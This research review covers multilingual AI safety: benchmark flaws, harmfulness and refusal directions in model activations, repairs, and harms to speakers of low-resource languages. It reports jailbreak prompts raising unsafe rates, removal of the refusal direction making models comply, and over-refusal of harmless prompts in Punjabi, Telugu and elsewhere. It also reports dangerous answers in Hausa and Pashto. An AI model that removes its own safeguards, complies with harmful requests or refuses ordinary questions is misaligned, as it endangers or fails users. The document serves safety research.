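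The time adaptation takes helps explain why translated tests remain common. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, translating a task that was not tied to any country took 10 to 25 minutes, while adapting a task to a Korean setting took 30 to 60. At that rate, adapting the benchmark's 670 country-specific tasks would take 335 to 670 hours of skilled work for one language. The adapted tasks would still cover the same harms, and finding new local ones takes further work.

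Some of the original English requests are also flawed. One MultiJail request asks how to *prevent* criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model judge rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refuses these requests is scored as safe even though it has failed to help.

### Differences that an average hides

Equal average unsafe rates can hide a serious weakness in each language. For example, a model might have an unsafe rate of 10% in both English and Javanese, but give harmful answers about drugs in English and about weapons in Javanese. Comparing unsafe rates request by request is also difficult, because some requests are harder to handle safely in every language and some models are less safe overall.

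Item response theory, which educational researchers developed for analysing exams, separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so a pupil who happened to get hard questions is not penalised.

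Zhang and colleagues treated models as the pupils, harmful requests as the questions and safe replies as the correct answers. They added terms for language:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's overall safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English
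- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, the language's overall effect on difficulty
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In an invented case, let θ = 1, α = 1, and β = δ = 0. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe reply is σ(1), or 73%. If Javanese has γ = 0.3, the chance falls to σ(0.7), or 67%, for a typical request, and to σ(−0.3), or 43%, for a request about weapons with τ = 1. The average for Javanese would show the drop for typical requests but not the larger drop for weapons requests.

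γ and τ are hard to tell apart. If every request is harder in Javanese by the same amount, the equation fits equally well whether that amount is assigned to the language (γ) or to each request (τ). The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also made the method favour small values of τ unless the replies gave good evidence for larger ones.

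The extra difficulty was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% of the other 275 requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the seven other languages. Bengali, which is also low-resource in this test, was among the seven, so a language's resource tier did not determine the result. Large gaps were more common for requests about theft, property crime and weapons than for requests about discrimination.

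These gaps help predict whether a model's reply will be safe. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and measured how well they could be predicted using AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The full equation scored 0.940, and without τ it scored 0.888. Predictions based only on each language's average safety rate scored 0.531, so knowing that a request is in Swahili is very little help in predicting whether the reply will be safe unless one also knows the request and the model.

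Bad translations and unreliable judging do not account for most of the gaps. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Judges disagreed modestly more often on replies to the 100 requests with the largest gaps in either direction (17.7%) than on the other replies (9.8%).

The list of problem requests is less certain than the general pattern. When the researchers replaced English with other languages as the baseline, the lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared only a little over half their requests. The choice of anchors is also a weakness. In simulations where half the requests were harder in other languages and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were among the harder requests, which is worse than choosing at random. If low-resource languages make many requests harder at once, the method could mistake some of that for a general effect of the language. The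 method performed much better in simulations that resembled the study's own estimates, but those estimates depend on the same anchors.

The method also helps to check the finding that English was the least safe language in 22 of 61 configurations. That count overstates the independent evidence, because many configurations are the same model at different settings. English was least safe for 6 of the 16 distinct models. With other languages as the baseline, the number of configurations stayed between 19 and 22, so the choice of English did not produce the result. The clearest cases were the Grok versions that answer without extended reasoning, which had unsafe rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. They also had the lowest estimates of overall safety.

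Some reversals may still come from prompts that become less effective in translation, as the expert-written prompts in *ROK-FORTRESS* seem to have done. Those prompts scored about 10 points lower for harm in Korean than in English on a 100-point scale. For the short, direct versions, Lee and colleagues instead measured compliance, which was only 0.9 percentage points lower in Korean. An attacker who refined prompts in Korean might get a different result.

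## Why does refusal weaken, and can it be repaired?

Refusal weakens in low-resource languages mainly because models are trained on little text in them and learn to refuse mostly from English examples. Researchers disagree about what this does inside a model. Some find that the model's internal activity still separates harmful requests from harmless ones but does not lead to a refusal, while others find that the separation is weak. Several teams have partly repaired refusal, in one case with only 64 example requests per language. Nearly all these repairs were tested on small open-weight models, and some make the model worse at other things.

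### What training leaves out

Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly helps in languages that the main training text covers well, so more safety training may do little for languages it barely covers. Under-represented scripts add to the problem. A model splits text into short units called tokens, and it tends to break words in these scripts into many small fragments, which it represents less well. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested small models in four African languages. Amharic was affected most, and one model answered a request for antidepressants with strings of letters that are not Amharic words.

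Some of these failures have more to do with comprehension than with safety, because a model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to recognize that it is dangerous. The small models that Nawal and colleagues audited could identify the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in Swahili, Haitian Creole, Igbo and Lao. Larger and commercial models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages.

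The other cause is the shortage of safety examples outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives three reasons why this shortage persists. Recruiting native speakers to write and judge harmful requests is slow and expensive. Machine translation keeps the English original's references to people, places and groups. Asking a language model to write or translate the requests often fails because a model with good safety training refuses.

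As a result, a small open model may have had no safety training in a language at all. Oppong and colleagues wanted to include a moderately resourced language with deliberate safety training for comparison, but they say no open-weight model with 7 to 8 billion parameters has one.

Later training can also undo safety training. Upadhayay and Behzadan, cited in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that teaching a safety-trained model a new language can weaken its refusals even if all the new examples are harmless. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa may therefore make it less safe while improving its fluency, and would notice only if it tested refusals again.

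### The harmfulness direction

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because nothing inside it registers the request as harmful, or because something does but no refusal follows. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the model's internal activity. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers calculate a harmfulness direction from activations in four steps:

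1. They choose a layer and record the activation at the last token of each request, *h(x)*.
2. They average the activations of the harmful requests (μ_H) and, separately, those of the harmless ones (μ_N).
3. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the harmfulness direction, *v*.
4. They project a new request's activation onto *v*, which gives a single number, the harmfulness score *s(x)*.

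In symbols:

*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

*s(x)* = *h(x)* · *v*

The double bars mean length. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the new request is slightly closer to the harmless average.

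Researchers can also make a model more likely to refuse by adding the direction to its activations, or less likely by removing the part of the activations that lies along it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tried this in 14 languages. Removing the direction calculated from English requests made models answer many more harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well, so refusals in different languages must depend partly on the same internal mechanism.

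Wang and colleagues attributed weak refusal outside English to models' poor separation of harmful and harmless requests, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they tested.

### Scores that separate but stay too low

Aziz and colleagues think that explanation is incomplete. They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages they studied. They measured separation with AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far better than guessing even in the worst low-resource cases. Some languages with high AUC still had very low refusal rates.

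What changed was the level of the scores. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than harmful requests in high-resource ones. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6:

| Language | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | All three harmful ones |
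| Khmer | 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0 | None |

The AUC is 1 in both languages because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But all the Khmer scores are below the refusal threshold of 6, so the model answers every Khmer request. With a threshold of 2, the model would refuse only the harmful requests in Khmer, but in English it would also refuse the harmless request that scored 3.

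Real models behave somewhat as if they had such a simple threshold, although they do not. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen's activations, the model refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages. It needed larger amounts to reach its highest refusal rate in those languages than in high-resource ones.

Low scores are only part of the explanation. In Amharic, a classifier that read Qwen's activations labelled 83.6% of harmful requests as harmful, and the researchers added the direction to those requests. For 52.1% of all harmful requests, the classifier caught the request but Qwen still did not refuse it, so something later in the process must also have failed.

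Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for that later step in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. They paired harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the English harmfulness direction was very similar to those of the Indian languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). But the signal was stronger in English, where the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

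The change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal was almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction (cosine similarity of at most 0.10) and was largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 experts, which are specialised sub-networks. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the final layer. The model could therefore detect harm in Tamil but fail to produce a refusal, though Kompella and Mahajan present this only as a candidate explanation. Sarvam-30B may also detect harm in Tamil better than a general-purpose model does in Khmer, because its developers built it for Indian languages.

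### Under a tenth of the English signal

In August 2026 Oppong and colleagues reported a much weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the averages in the same way but did not scale the result to a length of 1. They then calculated how much of the English difference, *r*_English, reappears in another language:

retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_other) / (*r*_English · *r*_English) × 100%

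For Twi, a language of Ghana, in Llama, the numerator is 0.843 and the denominator is 14.415. The retained share is 0.843 / 14.415 = 5.8%. These are the results for literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. Localised prompts gave a similar picture, with 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and less than 7% everywhere else.

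Harmful and harmless requests can still be well separated when the retained share is small but positive, because the share measures the distance between the two groups' average scores, not how much the individual scores overlap. Suppose the averages are 10 points apart in English and 0.58 points apart in Twi. If every Twi score is within 0.1 points of its group's average, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one.

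The six negative values are harder to explain. A negative value means that the average harmful request in that language scored lower along the English direction than the average harmless one. Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. In three of those four combinations, Oppong and colleagues found harmful requests on the wrong side of harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually scored higher. The two studies differed in several ways:

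| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English only |
| Layer | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen | 16 in both |
| Harmful requests | Machine translations | Machine translations corrected by native speakers, and localised versions |
| Harmless requests | Translations of the same English requests in every language | Unrelated text collections in each language |

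The harmless requests are a more likely cause of the disagreement than the choice of layer. Layer choice could matter in Llama, but in Qwen the two teams used neighbouring layers and still disagreed. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless text from a collection of English–Twi sentence pairs for Twi, from general instruction datasets for Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, and from a prompt-safety dataset for English. Subtracting averages of such different texts captures differences in topic, length and style as well as harm, and those differences vary between languages.

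Aziz and colleagues' method makes languages easier to compare, but it may exaggerate the separation between harmful and harmless requests. The two sets came from different English datasets, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style that survive translation. Closely matched pairs like those used for Sarvam-30B would reduce this problem, but neither team used them in Amharic or Swahili.

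The two teams' interpretations agree more than their numbers do. Oppong and colleagues also suggest that models represent the harmful idea without routing it to a refusal. They point out that the differences for literal and localised prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. But they calculated both differences by subtracting the same harmless average, which can make them look similar regardless of what the model understood.

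They also estimate that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a refusal. This estimate covers only a fixed list of standard phrases, so it is not a refusal rate. Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests in the 23-language study.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

A test from October 2026 suggests that the answer depends on the language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the requests that Wang's team had used and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in this table is the silhouette score, which is close to 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct:

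| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with | After adding the English direction | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian, but only about halfway in Bashkir and Tajik, where the separation was also much weaker. Both explanations therefore seem to apply in those two languages. Qwen had some ability to refuse that it did not normally use, but its activations also did not clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

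The similarity between refusal directions also varied by layer. At layer 30, which worked best for English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, but the two were most alike around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match came earlier, around layers 20 to 25. A study that examines one fixed layer, as Oppong's did for its main results, could miss a signal in other layers.

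Ivanova tested only one model and used machine translations. No native speaker checked them; the review relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which are related to the three languages to varying degrees. Bad translations could explain some of the weak separation in Bashkir, where this check was least reliable.

### Recalibrating a model's existing signal

If the signal is present but too low, a developer may be able to adjust the threshold instead of retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to read an activation once per request. If the classifier labels the request harmful, the method adds the high-resource harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer. Otherwise, it removes the direction to make an unnecessary refusal less likely.

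The classifier learned from high-resource examples, with or without 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. These are the average selectivity scores over six low-resource languages:

| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

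With the local examples, the new method raised average selectivity by about 20 points, from about 34 in the unrepaired models to 54.5. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. Comparing the new method with these two exaggerates its benefit, because CAST left average selectivity almost unchanged and AdaSteer lowered it, mostly by making the models refuse harmless requests.

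The local examples were essential for Llama, which became less selective without them. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came from high-resource data alone.

The side effects were small. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about 3 percentage points on average, though Qwen's rose from 39.8% to 48.6% in Yoruba. The models took 0.7% to 2.2% longer to answer, and their exam scores in four of the languages hardly changed. But the repaired models still refused only 67.2% of harmful requests, compared with 87.9% in high-resource languages before any repair.

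The method also increased refusals of locally written harmful prompts. On IndoSafety, the Indonesian test, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1%, Gemma's from 14.9% to 88.7% and Llama's from 16.2% to 60.4%. These prompts are all harmful, so the results do not measure how often the models would refuse ordinary Javanese or Sundanese questions. The classifier was weakest on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where requests may contain no obviously dangerous words.

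The causes of the remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that still got through, so a better threshold could catch many of them. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 67.8% of such requests, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a model fails before choosing a repair.

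### Training in many languages

Further safety training changes the model itself and needs far more data. Neuwinger and colleagues produced that data automatically, using software that replaces the dangerous words in an English request with labelled blanks so that a language model will translate the harmless-looking remainder. The software then fills in the blanks in the target language, sometimes with local groups, institutions or events. Filling the same blanks with harmless words gives a matching harmless request. They produced more than a million requests in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones.

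They trained four small open models on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, a step called preference training. This table gives results before and after both stages, on a separate set of requests in up to 60 languages:

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
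| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |

All four models either gave far fewer harmful answers or had given few to begin with. But all four also got worse at maths, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues think the loss in maths may come partly from the quality of the general instructions they mixed in, in which case better data could reduce it. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless.

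These results average over high- and low-resource languages, so they do not show how much models improved in Khmer or Yoruba. However, models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it covered. Training only in English seems to carry over less well. Neuwinger and colleagues say that refusals learned in English transfer unevenly, citing *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which studied preference training in 12 European languages.

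Targeting the training may make it more effective. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a method that concentrates on the internal pathways languages share. On MultiJail, the method reduced the success rate of harmful requests in less-resourced languages from 49.5% to 10.8% in one model and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another.

The quality of the examples matters too. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another attempt, researchers trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this training raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because the models also learned from ambiguous answers that were only partly refusals.

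### Editing parts of the model

A third approach changes only the parts of a model that seem responsible for safety. Lemofouet and colleagues describe sparse weight editing, which identifies a small set of weights linked to safety and calculates a correction to them without further training. The correction moves the model's internal representations of harmful requests in low-resource languages towards the region where it refuses. In eight languages and two model families, this lowered attack success rates with little effect on reasoning. Another method, Soteria, adjusts the components that contribute most to harmful answers in a particular language.

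It is difficult to find the right part of a model to edit. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan identified a component in the last layer that worked against refusal. When they halved its strength, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. It refused only one of 35 harmless requests, and became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a common measure of prediction error rising by 9%. Strengthening one of the components that promote refusal ruined the model's fluency and produced no clean refusals. Editing individual sub-components had almost no effect, although many replies in that test reached the length limit before the model had decided whether to refuse.

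A second model, Qwen3-30B, had a similar pair of opposing components, but changing them had a weaker effect. A developer would probably need to repeat the search for each new model.

### Local guard models

Guard models can work with any chatbot, including a commercial one whose internal activations outsiders cannot see. Lemofouet and colleagues review several built for particular regions. SEALGuard covers nine languages and was trained on about 266,000 translated and locally sourced prompts from South-East Asia. Its rate of successful defence was 48% higher than Llama Guard's. LionGuard 2, made for Singapore, handles local harms and Singlish, a local variety of English mixed with words from other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and its developers found that simply adding translated training data made it worse.

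UbuntuGuard is a test set that measures how well guard models apply safety policies in African languages. It can reveal weaknesses in those models but does not block unsafe content itself.

Azime and colleagues trained a guard model for ten African languages. It has only 270 million parameters, small enough for organisations with little computing power. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but their main comparison is with ShieldGemma 9B, which did little better than chance (an F1 score of 53.1%). More encouragingly, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6% at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Knowledge of the language seems to have mattered more than specialisation in safety.

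The same data can also improve a chatbot directly. Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of good answers and refusals, and its score at recognising harmful prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. It also gave fewer garbled answers to harmful requests and more proper refusals.

Translating each message into English and screening the translation may be cheaper still. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that this detects toxic text better than multilingual classifiers do in most low-resource languages. The method needs no safety data in the original language, but it fails whenever the translation loses the harmful meaning.

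### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Data needed | Measured gain | Side effects | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration (Aziz and colleagues) | 64 requests per language, plus high-resource examples | Selectivity from about 34 to 54.5 | About 3 points more over-refusal | Three open models, 7–9 billion parameters |
| Multilingual training (Neuwinger and colleagues) | Over a million generated requests | Unsafe answers down to 1.3–2.9% | 7 to 16 points lost in maths; sometimes more over-refusal | Four open models, 7–8 billion |
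| Damping one component (Kompella and Mahajan) | Matched requests to locate the component | 54% of answered harmful requests became refusals | Slightly worse text prediction | One open model, 30 billion |
| Small African guard model (Azime and colleagues) | About 950 checked prompts per language, plus generated ones | Competitive with a weak 9-billion guard | Less accurate in African languages than in English | A separate 0.27-billion model |

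The gains are not directly comparable because each team used different requests, languages and measures. Recalibration and damping require access to a model's internals, so only the owner of a closed model such as ChatGPT could apply them. None of these teams repaired a closed model, and leading models may respond differently to the repairs.

Some repairs take little work. This matters for Heeks's argument, in which a workable alternative design is a sign that an inequality is not inherent in a system. A business that builds a Khmer chatbot on Gemma could collect 64 Khmer requests and raise refusals of harmful requests from 74.3% to 90.9%, while refusals of harmless ones would rise from 5.4% to 8.2%. If it kept the weaker version, it could not plausibly blame the Khmer language for the weaker protection. This reasoning applies less strongly to a business using Qwen in Amharic, because the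 model still failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful requests after the same repair. That business would have to train the model further, add a guard model or choose a different model.

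## What harms reach speakers who ask ordinary questions?

Refusal tests mostly cover users who want something dangerous. Deng and colleagues distinguished these users from those who come across unsafe content unintentionally. To imitate deliberate attackers, they added an English jailbreak prompt, which is text written to get a model to break its safety rules, to each translated request. This raised GPT-4's average unsafe rate across nine non-English languages from 6.0% to 40.7%, and ChatGPT's from 10.2% to 80.9%. English offered little protection, since ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English under the same attack was 72.1%.

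The test of unintended exposure used the same 315 harmful requests without the jailbreak text. Most came from a collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model, and the researchers had excluded general questions. The results therefore cover plainly worded dangerous requests and don't show what happens when someone asks about a fever. Some people who make such dangerous requests mean no harm to anyone else and badly need a good answer. In the paper's opening example, ChatGPT's safeguards worked when a user asked in English or Chinese how to cut themselves unnoticed, but its replies in Thai and Swahili were unsafe.

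Ordinary questions need different tests because someone who asks how to treat malaria, for example, may be harmed by an answer that is wrong or lacks a warning, or by getting no answer at all. Researchers have counted all three failures in languages other than English, but they have not measured whether these failures injured anyone.

### Twelve languages of South Asia

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests language models on subjects that people in South Asia argue about every day, including caste, religion, gender, health and politics. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into twelve languages, making 6,000 prompts. The languages include Hindi, which has a moderate amount of digital text, and Odia and Kannada, which have much less. Most prompts assert or ask for something harmful, but 125 of the 500 are harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

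Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 answers into four groups. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refused | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
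| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Across all ten models, 18.7% of answers were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. "Unsafe" is broader here than in the refusal tests, because GPT-4o's instructions also included factually wrong or misleading answers. A mistake about a harmless topic could count as unsafe, which may partly explain the high figures for the two small models.

The main finding is that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. Requiring all twelve to match is a strict standard, because even if each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12).

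Labelling mistakes could cause much of the disagreement. The researchers checked 400 answers and found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were random, even a model that behaved identically in every language would get twelve matching labels only about 22% of the time.

Some changes of label also make no difference to safety. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or "refused". In Kannada, it labelled a reply that discouraged arson "safe" and one that declined to teach shoplifting "refused". A model that refused the same request in all twelve languages could therefore count as inconsistent.

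A model can also be consistent across languages without being safe. Qwen1.5's share of safe answers varied the least between languages of any model's, but only because it gave so few safe answers in any of them.

Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Labelling probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because GPT-4o's agreement with human labels was only somewhat lower in those three languages (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.63) than in Hindi (0.69) and Marathi (0.65). The 60,000 answers are all to prompts in South Asian languages, so they cannot show how much worse off these speakers are than English speakers.

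### Harmless questions that get no answer

Refusing a harmless question can also harm the person who asked it. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali. Qwen1.5 refused 33.6% in Hindi, more than in any of the other eleven languages, although Hindi has more digital text than most of them. Newer and larger models also refused harmless prompts in some languages, with Llama 4 refusing 23.2% in Telugu.

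The labels do not distinguish refusals of questions classified as dangerous from replies stating that the model cannot read Punjabi. The user gets no answer in either case, but the remedies differ. Less cautious safety training would help with the first problem, while the second requires a model with better Punjabi. A model that refuses many harmless questions may still offer little protection, as Aziz and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 in Yoruba.

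Leading models still give off-target replies to some requests in African languages. *TukaBench* (2026) measured how often 16 models answered harmful requests with a reply that was neither harmful nor a refusal, usually because it was off-target. The average was 6.1% in English and 20.1% across Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21.9% to 44.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 8.4% to 12.6%. The rates for everyday questions could be quite different. A model labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of native speakers less than 60% of the time in Yoruba and Igbo.

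### Poisons and medicines in Hausa

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on modest hardware, through its official website. Asked in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya* and *shinkafar bera*, the model described *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, as a nutritious leaf. It described *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison made from aluminium phosphide, as an edible insect and listed its contents per 100 grams.

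These answers seem to result more from missing vocabulary than from a failure to refuse. The model apparently had not learned the Hausa name for aluminium phosphide and generated a false meaning for it. It did not describe aluminium phosphide itself as safe to eat. Training it to decline dangerous requests would not help unless it also learned that the name refers to a poison.

The study shows that such errors can happen, but not how often. Inuwa-Dutse printed six prompts without giving the total number of tests, and rated the failures as 100% reproducible without stating the number of runs. The method was also adversarial, starting with neutral questions, then introducing a false or biased premise, and using phrases such as "thank you" to encourage the model. Even the printed questions about poison assume that the product has health benefits. Inuwa-Dutse did not ask the model the same questions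 in English.

Inuwa-Dutse surveyed 61 people about the two products, and 98% knew that they were toxic. The survey confirms that the model was badly wrong, but it suggests that few adults in that community would believe the model. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes the case as a model "deployed in Hausa", which could imply that a company had launched a Hausa service, but the test used a general website for trying out the model.

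In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about ordinary health questions. They wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. One was about a feverish child who could not drink, and another was about whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well could stop treatment after two months. Stopping early can produce drug-resistant tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

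Five small models that run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. They included versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the families that Aziz and colleagues tested. A leading Google model, accessed through the Gemini API, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the small local models caused the low Hausa scores, not the language or the medical questions.

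That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on very few answers from Gemini. Five local models answering twelve questions in two languages would produce 120 answers, and the raters scored 128. Many calls to Gemini had failed, and the published averages add up exactly if the other eight answers were all Gemini's and all about tuberculosis. The fair comparison would then be this one:

| Tuberculosis questions only (calculated from the published averages) | English | Hausa |
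|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The difference is still large, but it comes from four questions. If this reading is right, the study provides no evidence that Gemini can give good advice on malaria in Hausa.

The average for the local models also combines different kinds of failure. A score of 0 meant a wrong, missing or unintelligible answer, so an average of −0.03 suggests answers that were closer to useless than to harmful. MedGemma, one of the two medically trained models, timed out on most Hausa questions. Llama sometimes answered in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Qwen and Llama also gave fluent but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient might follow it.

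The two raters, neither of whom had clinical training, disagreed about what counts as harm (kappa was 0.22). Most disputed cases were garbled or evasive answers to emergencies. One rater counted an answer as harmful if it failed to tell a parent to go to hospital, while the other counted only harmful content. In the first set of labels, 38% of local models' answers were harmful in Hausa and 5% in English. The Hausa figure was 25% after the researchers agreed to count failed answers to emergencies as harmful, but not garbled answers to routine questions.

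Patients also use chatbots to translate medical documents. According to *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), an earlier study found that ChatGPT and Google Translate translated hospital discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese about as well as professionals, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

### Questions from asylum seekers

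Advice that is sensible for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a Farsi answer that told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could expose the refugee to the government they had fled. The organisation's linguists compared answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The gaps in accuracy and tone were largest in Pashto and Sorani, which have much less text than Arabic and Farsi, both medium-resource languages.

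One question came from an undocumented person who had chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, could not see a doctor and wanted herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list any, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised medical care. It never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. A refusal would have protected this person, who had no harmful intent.

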